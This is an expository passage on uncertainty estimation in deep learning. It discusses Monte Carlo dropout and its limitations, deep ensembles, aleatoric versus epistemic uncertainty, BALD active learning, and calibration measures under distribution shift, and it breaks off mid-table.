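The precision τ is one divided by the noise variance. It follows from the training settings as τ = p l² / (2Nλ), where p is the probability that a unit stays on, l is the prior length-scale, N is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

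Suppose five passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.2 and 1.8. Their mean is 2.0. The squared deviations are 0, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, so their variance is 0.08. If the noise variance is 0.04, the total variance is 0.12, and the prediction is 2.0 ± 0.35. If all five passes had given 2.0, only the noise variance would remain, and the prediction would be 2.0 ± 0.20.

The method was attractive mainly for its convenience, since it works on a network already trained with dropout and the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. In a post about his thesis, Gal added that keeping the same units switched off for every input amounts to drawing one function from the approximate posterior. The samples are therefore comparable to random curves drawn from a Gaussian process.

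The derivation has a weak point. A Gaussian prior gives no probability to a weight being exactly zero, while dropout gives this a sizeable probability, so the divergence between the two is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani avoided this by replacing each exact value with a very narrow Gaussian. In *Deep Insights*, the sixth chapter of his thesis, Gal acknowledged that the bound on the evidence loosens as these Gaussians narrow, and diverges when their width reaches zero. Even without this problem, minimising a divergence would only find the best q that dropout can express, which may still be a poor match for the posterior.

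### The experiments in the dropout paper

Gal and Ghahramani first tested extrapolation. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, then used them to predict values well beyond the data. With dropout turned off after training, the network predicted a nonsensical value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel gave similarly bad values, but with wide error bars. The width of Monte Carlo dropout's error bars depended on the network's nonlinear function. They kept growing away from the data with ReLU units but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off.

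They also trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and showed it 12 images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes, the scores for the middle images varied so much that the ranges for different digits overlapped. A person could use such a spread to decide that an image needs a human label, but this example covers only one rotated digit and doesn't establish an error rate.

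The larger comparison used small networks with 50 hidden units on ten regression data sets, which ranged from 308 yachts to 515,345 songs. The measure was the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a method gives to the true answers. It penalises wrong predictions and error bars that are too wide or too narrow. Dropout scored higher than two specialised methods on all ten sets. On Boston house prices, it scored −2.46, compared with −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation (a method by Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams) and −2.90 for an older variational method.

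This is weaker evidence about uncertainty than it seems. Gal and Ghahramani also ran the Boston test with the dropout probability set to zero, which leaves a single set of weights and the same noise level for every input. That network scored −2.59, about the same as probabilistic backpropagation, so a method can evidently do well on this benchmark without varying its uncertainty from one input to another.

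The benchmark also led to some unfair comparisons, usually to dropout's disadvantage. Gal and Ghahramani had limited their training time to match a rival's, and reported that training ten times longer improved their results considerably. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines*, found that later papers compared their own models, trained to convergence, with the time-limited dropout scores.

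In a final experiment, a simulated agent moved through a two-dimensional world, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. Before each move it ran one dropout pass and took the action that pass rated best, so it experimented more where passes disagreed. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by occasional random moves took 175. After about 1,000 batches the dropout agent seemed to stop improving. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to its continued random sampling, as one would expect if the spread between passes doesn't shrink as the agent learns.

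### A spread that does not shrink with data

Ian Osband made this objection in general terms in 2016, pointing out that if the dropout rate stays fixed, the spread of the outputs need not fall as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer gave a short proof of this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Training minimises the average loss over the data, plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every data point a hundred times leaves the average unchanged, so the best weights are the same, and so is the distribution of outputs. In the coin example, the uncertainty would be the same after 300 heads as after three.

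A network with a single weight shows the size of the problem. Suppose it estimates a constant from observations that all equal 1, with noise of variance 1 and a standard Gaussian prior on the weight. For N observations, the table compares the exact posterior with dropout at a rate of 0.1, using the formula for the linear case from *Deep Insights*.

| Observations | Exact posterior | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
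| 4 | 0.80 ± 0.45 | 0.72 ± 0.24 |
| 400 | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.30 |
| 40,000 | 1.00 ± 0.005 | 0.90 ± 0.30 |

Dropout is overconfident with four observations, and with 40,000 its error bar is 60 times too wide. The spread grows slightly with more data because the weight decay here weakens as data accumulate, as the theory requires. In a large network, many units contribute to each prediction, so switching one off changes the prediction less, but the spread still depends more on the dropout rate than on the amount of data.

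Osband and colleagues admitted that exact duplicates are a somewhat contrived case. Learning the dropout rate is also a good reply to their objection. Gal proved that in linear regression the best rate falls to zero as the data grow without limit, so the approximate posterior shrinks to a point, as it should.

Learning the dropout rate worked less reliably in deeper networks. Gal tried a range of rates on networks with four hidden layers and checked whether the same rates gave the best variational objective and the best log-likelihood on new data. They did at two assumed noise levels, but at a third the objective was best with half the units switched off, even though predictions were better with no dropout. One of several explanations he suggested is that the dropout rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation, in which case optimising it this way has no clear justification.

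### Overconfidence between clusters of data

A learned dropout rate can fix the overall size of the spread but not its shape. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked whether the error bars can widen in a gap between two groups of data points. Three of the paper's four authors, including Turner, were at Cambridge. Foong and colleagues proved two results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer:

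- With Monte Carlo dropout on the hidden units, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so the variance anywhere between two inputs is at most the larger of the variances at those inputs.
- With independent Gaussian weights, the variance at a point between two inputs is at most the sum of the variances at those inputs. This holds on certain lines only, such as a line through the origin, at points closer to the origin than either end.

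Both results hold for every setting of the weights that the family allows, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot help. If the network is nearly certain at both clusters, it must also be nearly certain in the gap between them.

A network with two hidden units shows why. Let the output be f(x) = w₁ ReLU(x) + w₂ ReLU(−x) + b, with one cluster of data at x = −1 and another at x = 1. The output is w₁ + b at x = 1, w₂ + b at x = −1, and b at x = 0. If w₁, w₂ and b are independent, their variances add, so the output varies least at x = 0. For the network to be certain at the clusters and uncertain between them, its weights must be correlated. If b varies widely but w₁ and w₂ stay close to −b, the output varies widely at 0 but hardly at all at the clusters. Both approximations rule this out because they treat the output weights as independent.

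The general proof for dropout is similar. The output variance is a sum over units, where each term is the variance of the unit's output weight times the square of its ReLU value. The square of a ReLU is convex, and a sum of convex functions with positive multipliers is also convex, so the output variance is convex.

Foong and colleagues tested whether the exact posterior has the same limitation, using two clusters of points in two dimensions and a network of 50 hidden units. They computed reference predictions with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. The two were almost identical, and both had much wider error bars in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters. Monte Carlo dropout and independent Gaussians gave error bars as narrow in the gap as at the clusters. The overconfidence therefore came from the approximations,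 not from the network or its prior.

Foong and colleagues proved that in networks with at least two hidden layers, both families can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance arbitrarily closely. For independent Gaussians, the construction uses two units in the last hidden layer. One unit carries the desired mean to the output through a weight that hardly varies. The other computes the square root of the desired variance and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1. For dropout, the result requires that the inputs never drop out.

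Even if a good approximation exists, training may not find it. Foong and colleagues tested this by training deeper networks on the same two clusters. The approximate methods were often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap between the clusters, and adding layers did not help. In another test, they started training from weights that already gave suitably wide error bars in the gap, and the optimisation removed them. This suggests that the variational objective is at least partly responsible for the overconfidence.

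They also measured how much this hurts accuracy in practice, using a ship propulsion data set with 11,934 points and 14 inputs. Each method started with five labelled points and then chose 50 more, each time picking the point it was most uncertain about. The table gives the error on new data, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

| Method | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
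|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (limit of one hidden layer) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Independent Gaussians, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Independent Gaussians, three hidden layers | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, three hidden layers | 0.38 | 0.43 |

With one hidden layer, using the approximate error bars to choose points worked far worse than choosing at random. With independent Gaussians, no points were chosen from many of the clusters, including those nearest the centre. Foong and colleagues chose this data set because they had already seen the approximations fail on it, so the results show how severe the failures can be but don't measure how often they occur.

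Farquhar is more optimistic about depth. He argues that people judge simple distributions over weights too harshly because they ignore what the network does with them. Several layers can turn independent weights into a complicated distribution over predictions, and under mild conditions three sufficiently wide layers can produce any predictive distribution. He reports that in practice methods with independent weights do about as well as methods that model correlations, with less computation. A three-layer network he trained had clearly wider error bars in a gap in the data, though not as wide as those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

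Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Foong and colleagues compare error bars with near-exact ones on small problems with few inputs. Farquhar gives more weight to performance on large image sets, where a method can score well without anyone checking how it behaves in gaps between training data. Foong and colleagues' test is more relevant for a controller like PILCO, which has a handful of inputs and must act in states between those it has visited. This is less clear for an image classifier, because nobody has near-exact error bars to compare with at full scale.

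### Deep ensembles

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed a simpler method in 2017. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often about five, trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The prediction is the average of their outputs, and their disagreement indicates uncertainty. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), a paper on reinforcement learning, had already used disagreement this way and claimed reasonable uncertainty estimates from networks with random starting weights and resampled data.

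Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. An ensemble has no explicit prior and averages its members' predictions equally, whatever their posterior probability. Andrew Gordon Wilson, the former Cambridge student, and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that treating ensembles as an alternative undervalues them. In their view, the core of the Bayesian approach is averaging over different weight settings that all explain the data. An ensemble samples several distant peaks of the posterior, while a Gaussian fitted around one peak covers only the area near that peak, so the ensemble may approximate the predictive distribution more closely.

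The training objective for the network with a single weight has just one minimum, so all the members of an ensemble end up with the same weight and make the same predictions, even after only four observations. Osband and colleagues fixed this by training each member on its own copy of the data with fresh noise added, and by using a penalty that pulls its weight towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. The weight then equals the sum of the noisy observations and the prior draw, divided by N + 1. Its standard deviation across members is 1/√(N + 1), exactly that of the true posterior. This method is also exact for any linear model with Gaussian noise.

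For deep networks, Osband and colleagues used a variant in which each ensemble member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random network. Training makes the first network cancel the random one where there are data, but not elsewhere, so the members disagree where data are missing. An ensemble without the random networks can fail badly for an agent that has never received a reward, because all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited.

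A plain ensemble is therefore not a posterior in the one case where the posterior is easy to compute. In deep networks, the ensemble members do reach different solutions, but nothing guarantees that they disagree by the right amount. Farquhar proposes judging approximations by how useful they are for decisions, which avoids the argument about whether to call ensembles Bayesian. By that standard, ensembles have been hard to beat.

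### What a better posterior changes

If the approximations cause the trouble, a more accurate posterior should give better predictions, but Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that it often did not. They sampled the weights of deep networks for images and text, and found that predictions from the posterior were worse than those from ordinary training. Predictions improved when they used what they called a cold posterior, which is the posterior sharpened by raising it to a power greater than one. Raising it to the tenth power is like counting both the prior and every data point ten times, which Bayes' rule does not justify. They judged their sampling accurate enough and suspected the prior, since the usual independent Gaussians on the weights may imply strange assumptions about the functions the network computes. In an extreme example from Foong and colleagues, a standard Gaussian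 prior on every weight of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units implies outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000, even when the data have been scaled to vary by about 1.

In 2021 Izmailov, Wilson and two colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks, using the full data set at every step, which took far more computation than would be practical for any ordinary project. Their samples predicted better than ordinary training and deep ensembles, without any sharpening. The researchers traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, the practice of adding flipped or shifted copies of the training images. Deep ensembles also matched the near-exact posterior's predictions more closely than standard variational inference did, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's reading of ensembles.

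The same experiments weakened the safety argument. When the test images differed from the training images, for example because of added noise, the near-exact posterior generalised surprisingly poorly, and ordinary training could do better.

Izmailov and colleagues offered an explanation in another paper that year. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The weights attached to it never affect the output during training, so the data provide no information about them and their posterior equals their prior. If noise then makes the pixel bright, each sampled network multiplies it by a random weight. With 100 such pixels at value 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the input of every hidden unit. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes the unused weights to zero, so the bright pixels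 have no effect.

The posterior is defensible here because the data don't show what a bright corner means. But a person looking at the image knows that it means nothing, and better computation cannot add that knowledge if the prior lacks it. Comparing the methods that need less computation under such shifts requires measuring their calibration.

### Scalable methods in 2026

By 2024, researchers were having to defend Bayesian deep learning. In a position paper that year, Theodore Papamarkou and many co-authors argued that large-scale AI still needs it. They thought the focus on predictive accuracy with large image and language data sets had led people to neglect uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data. They acknowledged that the methods had unsolved problems, and saw promise in combining them with large pretrained models.

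The computation needed for training has since become less of an obstacle. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) builds on IVON, a variational method that learns a mean and a variance for every weight with nearly the same amount of computation as AdamW, a standard training algorithm. The paper cites earlier results in which IVON gave better uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout. IVON still uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, as Hinton and van Camp did in 1993. Foong and colleagues' theorem about shallow networks does not apply to networks this deep, but their finding that training can discard good error bars is still a reason to check IVON's uncertainty estimates.

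Prediction now takes the most computation, because averaging over the weights requires many passes through a large network. Wieczorek and colleagues replace these passes with a calculation that carries a mean and a variance through each layer, which takes two to three times as much computation as a single ordinary pass. They then had a system withhold its least confident answers until the error rate among the rest was within a set limit, and measured how many inputs it could still answer.

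With at most 0.5% errors allowed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, a network that used only the mean weights could classify 7.1% of the images. The new method raised this to 10.8%, but rescaling the mean network's scores, which requires no distribution over weights, raised it to 10.2%. The benefit was clearer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, with at most 1% errors allowed. The new method raised the share from 52.8% to 56.9%, while rescaling lowered it to 51.9%.

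## Uncertainty from ignorance, uncertainty from noise, and calibration

A prediction can be uncertain for different reasons, but a system that withholds its least confident answers doesn't distinguish between them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate could easily be wrong.

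In the first case, her doubt about the rain is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. In the second, she also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. The source of her doubt may make no difference if she has to issue a forecast now, but it matters if she can first collect more data or ask somebody who knows more.

Error bars that widen away from the data represent epistemic uncertainty, so the safety argument relies mostly on that kind. It also relies on calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right.

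### Splitting the uncertainty in a prediction

The usual way to separate the two kinds starts from entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of two outcomes has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and if the outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

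A Bayesian model's prediction for an outcome y is an average over many parameter settings θ. The entropy of that average splits exactly into two parts:

H[P(y | D)] = E[H[P(y | θ)]] + I(y; θ | D)

- H[P(y | D)] is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction.
- E[H[P(y | θ)]] is the expected entropy. It averages the entropies of the individual predictions, weighted by the posterior. This much doubt would remain, on average, if somebody revealed the right θ, so people read it as aleatoric uncertainty.
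- I(y; θ | D) is the mutual information between the outcome and θ. It is large when the individual predictions are confident but disagree, so people read it as epistemic uncertainty.

In practice, the members of an ensemble or the passes of Monte Carlo dropout stand in for samples of θ.

Suppose two ensembles both assign a patient a 50% chance of having a disease. In the first, every member predicts 0.5. The expected entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as noise. In the second, half the members predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01. Each member has an entropy of only 0.08 bit, so the remaining 0.92 bit counts as ignorance. Another test might show whether the patient has the disease in the second case, but the first ensemble gives no reason to expect that.

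The three observers of the coin also agreed on 50% before any new toss, but for different reasons.

| Observer | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Ignorance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (uniform prior) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Ben (50 heads and 50 tails already) | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Carl (certain the coin is fair) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Carl scores lowest on ignorance because he has ruled out every other possibility, although he has seen less evidence than Ben.

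When the prediction is a number, its variance can be split in a similar way. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) does this with the law of total variance. The aleatoric part is the average of the noise variances predicted under each parameter setting, and the epistemic part is the variance of the mean predictions across settings. In the earlier example of five dropout passes, the aleatoric part was 0.04 and the epistemic part was 0.08.

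### Choosing data by disagreement

One use for the split is deciding which data to collect. A hospital may hold thousands of scans, but a specialist has to spend time labelling each one. In active learning, the program chooses which examples the specialist should label. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), four Cambridge researchers, including Houlsby, Huszár and Ghahramani, proposed choosing the example with the highest mutual information. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it selects examples on which plausible parameter settings disagree most.

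They aimed to learn as much as possible about θ from each label. Calculating the expected information gain directly is difficult, because the program has to update the posterior for every candidate example and each of its possible labels. For a Gaussian process, θ is a whole function, so even the entropy of the posterior is poorly defined.

Mutual information is symmetric, however, so learning the label would give as much information about θ, on average, as learning θ would give about the label. Houlsby and colleagues could therefore work with the entropy of the label, which has only two possible values in a two-class problem, and use one posterior for all the candidates.

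A simpler method, maximum entropy sampling, picks the example with the highest total uncertainty. It would score both ensembles' patients at 1 bit, while BALD would score them at 0 and 0.92 bits. In a test with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, maximum entropy sampling performed poorly because it did not account for the noise.

Houlsby and colleagues also compared BALD with several rivals on a range of classification problems. They counted how many labels each method needed to reach 97.5% of the performance achievable by labelling everything. On average, every rival needed more labels than BALD, and the closest needed a median of 1.4 more, along with much more computation. Maximum entropy sampling did as well as BALD on many of the real data sets, which they took as a sign that those data contained little noise. They also extended BALD to preference learning, where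 each label records which of two items is preferred.

### Noise and ignorance in images

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the split to deep networks for images. Their network produces two numbers for each pixel, a prediction ŷ and a noise variance σ². Nobody has to label the noise, because the network learns it from the loss:

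loss = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term. If the error is 2, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.0, 4 gives 1.19, and 16 gives 1.51. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict high noise where it tends to make large errors. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal ran 50 dropout passes and measured how much the predictions varied.

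They tested this by estimating the distance to every point in outdoor photographs and by labelling every pixel of street scenes as road, footpath and so on. The noise estimates were high at the edges of objects and for distant points. The ignorance estimates were high for things rare in the training data, such as people in the photographs used for the distance task. In one street scene, the network failed to mark out the footpath, and only the ignorance estimate rose there.

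Kendall and Gal then trained networks on a quarter of the data and on all of it, and tested each network on familiar kinds of images and on indoor scenes. The table gives the average uncertainty estimates. The units differ between tasks and between noise and ignorance, so estimates can be compared only within the same task and kind of uncertainty.

| Task and test images | Noise, quarter of data | Noise, all data | Ignorance, quarter of data | Ignorance, all data |
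|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, familiar | 0.506 | 0.485 | 7.73 | 2.78 |
| Depth, indoor | 0.388 | 0.461 | 15.0 | 4.87 |
| Labelling, familiar | 0.106 | 0.111 | 1.96 | 1.36 |
| Labelling, indoor | 0.247 | 0.264 | 10.9 | 11.8 |

On familiar images, more data reduced ignorance and left noise roughly constant, as the definitions predict. Ignorance rose on indoor scenes in both tasks. Kendall and Gal concluded that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) to detect situations they have never seen, and that aleatoric uncertainty (noise) does not increase there.

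Kendall and Gal's own labelling results contradict the claim about aleatoric uncertainty, since the noise estimate more than doubled on indoor scenes. The depth results raise another problem, because training on more outdoor photographs cut the network's epistemic uncertainty about indoor scenes by two thirds. Outdoor photographs may help a network estimate indoor depth, but Kendall and Gal reported no error for the indoor images, so the table doesn't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

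The two estimates also overlapped. When Kendall and Gal modelled only one kind of uncertainty, the pixels ranked in much the same order of confidence whichever kind they chose. They suggested that each estimate partly makes up for the absence of the other. If so, a network's estimate of noise can include some uncertainty from ignorance.

Modelling both kinds of uncertainty raised accuracy on the street scenes only slightly, from 67.1% to 67.5% on a measure of overlap with the correct regions. Estimating the noise took almost no extra computation, but running 50 dropout passes often made prediction 50 times slower, which would turn 150 milliseconds per image into 7.5 seconds. That is far too slow for a moving car, and Kendall and Gal left real-time epistemic uncertainty to future research.

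### The dispute over "reducible" uncertainty

Kendall and Gal defined epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that enough data can explain away. Many researchers now call this kind reducible and uncertainty from noise irreducible. Gal had declined to use those words in his 2016 thesis because a more precise instrument can reduce noise too. For example, blur is noise to a program that has only a blurred scan to work from, but a better scanner would remove it.

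The thesis does show the expected pattern on an easy problem. Gal trained networks on 10 to 10,000 noisy points from a straight line, with the dropout rates learned during training. As the data grew, the disagreement between passes fell and the estimate of the noise improved.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities people use them for. "Aleatoric uncertainty" has meant four generally different quantities: the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, and the expected entropy in the formula above.

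The expected entropy is only the current model's estimate of what would remain after infinite data, and with little data it can be far off. Before the first toss, Anna attributes 0.28 bit of her uncertainty to ignorance, an average over all the coins she considers possible. Endless tossing would remove none of her one bit of uncertainty about the next toss if the coin is fair, and all of it if the coin has two heads.

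The same problem affects BALD, which uses that 0.28 as its score. In simple models where Bickford Smith and colleagues could calculate everything exactly, BALD was a rather poor estimate of how much uncertainty data would eventually remove, but a better estimate of how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation. They suggest this may be why BALD works in practice, since active learning usually looks only a short way ahead.

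Bickford Smith and colleagues would start instead from the decision somebody has to make. They define uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects from the action that looks best to her. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is the logarithmic penalty. The reducible part of the uncertainty is how much she can expect that loss to fall, given a particular learning method and source of new data.

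In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Robin Young uses a counterexample to show why the source of data matters. It works like the following case. In one room, somebody tosses a fair coin all day and records the results. In a second room, a coin is glued to the table, and nobody has looked at it. A model trained on the tosses has to predict which side of the glued coin faces up.

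The model has 1 bit of uncertainty. All of it is mutual information, because anyone who knew how the coin was glued would have no doubt left, so by the standard measure it is entirely epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is also defined as the part that more training data removes. By that definition this uncertainty is not epistemic, because a million more tosses in the first room would not reduce it, though one look into the second room would remove it.

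Young concludes that the measure and the definition contradict each other, and proposes three categories:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even if somebody reveals the right model
- epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source can reduce
- epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce

A defender of the old definition could reply that "reducible" means reducible by some kind of data. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but points out that people use the definition as if it meant reducible by more of the same data. For example, they send uncertain cases for more sampling, or test an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by checking that it shrinks as the training set grows.

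A near-complete separation between the two rooms has almost the same effect as a complete one. If one observation in a thousand comes from the second room, there is about a 90% chance that a training set of 100 observations doesn't include the glued coin. Safety problems often have this structure, because the situations that cause accidents are usually rare in the training data.

Data can create epistemic uncertainty, as measured by mutual information. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and let θ be one result and y the other. Knowing θ reveals nothing about y, so the mutual information is zero. If someone then announces whether the coins match, knowing θ determines y, and the mutual information rises to 1 bit. The total uncertainty about y is 1 bit both before and after the announcement, but it now counts as ignorance instead of noise.

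Young also argues that ensembles can miss epistemic uncertainty entirely. If training on many related problems teaches every network the best available answer for the glued coin, every network will output 0.5. Because they agree, the split counts all the uncertainty as noise, as it would for a fair toss. When networks instead fit a single data set exactly, Young finds that their disagreement comes from their random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting. In both cases, the disagreement fails to measure how much the networks could learn from the right data.

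### When every model is wrong

Splitting uncertainty into ignorance and noise assumes that one of the models under consideration is right. None of Anna's models is right for the machine that strictly alternates heads and tails. After 300 tosses, her method attributes 0.998 bit of her uncertainty to noise and only 0.002 bit to ignorance, so it counts the model's mistake as randomness in the machine.

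Haußmann and colleagues distinguish this problem, misspecification, from a shortage of data. With too little data, it is unclear which of the program's models is best, whereas misspecification means that even the best one is wrong and somebody has to widen the set of models or change their assumptions. In his thesis, Gal counts uncertainty about the model's structure as epistemic, but a posterior over one network's weights does not include it.

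If Anna's model took the previous toss as an input, nearly all the supposed noise would disappear. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Haußmann and colleagues mostly agree, but make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which standard physics treats as random whatever the model includes.

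A low epistemic estimate therefore shows only that the models under consideration agree. A system that asked for help only when that estimate was high would never ask about the alternating machine. Bickford Smith and colleagues draw a similar lesson: "Uncertainty alone is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model." They recommend checking predictions against an outside source of truth. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) includes that check in the measure by adding a bias term to the uncertainty terms.

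### Measuring calibration

The most common outside check is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

P(the prediction is right | its confidence is c) = c

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. For numerical predictions, people check coverage, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. Its 90% intervals should do so 90% of the time.

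A reliability diagram shows this as a graph. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, then plots the share that were right in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident one's fall below it. The expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the gaps in one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

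Here N is the total number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are the share of correct predictions and the average confidence in that bin. Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80% are correct, and 400 at 60% confidence, of which 65% are correct. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 8%.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A classifier that is right 99% of the time but always assigns its answers 60% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated. Anna's forecasts for the alternating machine are perfectly calibrated, because she gives heads a probability of 50% every time and heads comes up half the time, but they don't help her predict the next result.

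Proper scoring rules take both qualities into account. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and it is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating what she believes. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes there is a 70% chance of rain, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference, she would expect 0.42 and 0.30 for the same two forecasts, so she would do better to exaggerate. On the alternating machine, Anna's Brier score is 0.25, while somebody who spots the pattern scores 0.

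These measures cannot test the split between noise and ignorance one outcome at a time, because a forecast of 50% gets the same score whether the uncertainty comes from noise or ignorance. Forecasts for pairs of outcomes can test it. If every member of an ensemble predicts 0.5, the ensemble gives two outcomes of the same kind a 50% chance of matching. If half the members predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01, the chance is 98%.

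### How good calibration can hide overconfidence

Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions, each with 95% confidence. It is right on all 900 that involve familiar situations, but on only 50 of the 100 that involve unfamiliar ones. In total, 950 predictions are right, which is 95%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

In the unfamiliar cases, though, the system reports 95% confidence but is right 50% of the time, and all 50 errors are among these cases. A rule that sent every prediction below 90% confidence to a person would catch none of them, since the system's confidence is never below 95%. The good calibration also depends on the mix of cases. If half were unfamiliar, only 75% of the predictions would be right, and the ECE would be 20%.

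A better system would state 100% confidence in the familiar cases and 50% in the unfamiliar ones. Its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.025, compared with 0.0475 for the original system. A single average over all the cases still doesn't show which cases a system handles badly. Evaluators have to test the unfamiliar cases separately, so they need to know which ones those are.

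### Calibration under distribution shift

In 2017, Chuan Guo and three colleagues at Cornell made calibration a standard concern in deep learning. They compared a small 1990s-style image network with a much deeper modern one. The modern network was more accurate but far too confident, while the older network's confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

Guo and his colleagues found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked very well. It divides all of a network's class scores by one number, the temperature, chosen to give the best probabilities on data held back from training. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 3, the softmax gives the higher one 95%. A temperature of 2 reduces this to 82%. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. On one hard image set, the correction cut a deep network's ECE from about 17% to about 1%.

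Temperature scaling could not fix the system with 1,000 predictions. The system assigns 95% confidence to every prediction, so any temperature would change the familiar and unfamiliar cases by the same amount. Temperature scaling also assumes that future data will resemble the data used to choose the temperature.

Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested that assumption in 2019. They trained networks on ordinary images, then tested them on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other distortions. They also tested networks on text and advertising data. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data shifted further from the training data. Temperature scaling did well on familiar data but lost much of its advantage under shift, so good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration on shifted data. Deep ensembles did best overall under shift, usually ahead of Monte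 Carlo dropout, and an ensemble of about five networks gave most of the benefit.

The problem was still open in 2026. Haußmann and colleagues note that most methods are calibrated only for data from the same source as the training data, and that methods differ in whether their uncertainty rises after a shift. Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard, though they list calibration under shift among the open research questions. They also give some single-network methods, which measure how far an input lies from the training data, top ratings for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods need much less computation than an ensemble.

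Rankings like these may not carry over to problems with little data. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on one artificial and four real regression data sets, using 30 to 500 training examples. They drew 50 random training sets of each size and trained every method on each one. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for numerical predictions, and calculated the probability that one method's average score was truly better than another's.

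| Data set | Training examples | Probability that dropout beats a deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 30 | 0.014 |
| Artificial | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy efficiency | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy efficiency | 200 | 0.019 |
| Concrete strength | 200 | 0.450 |

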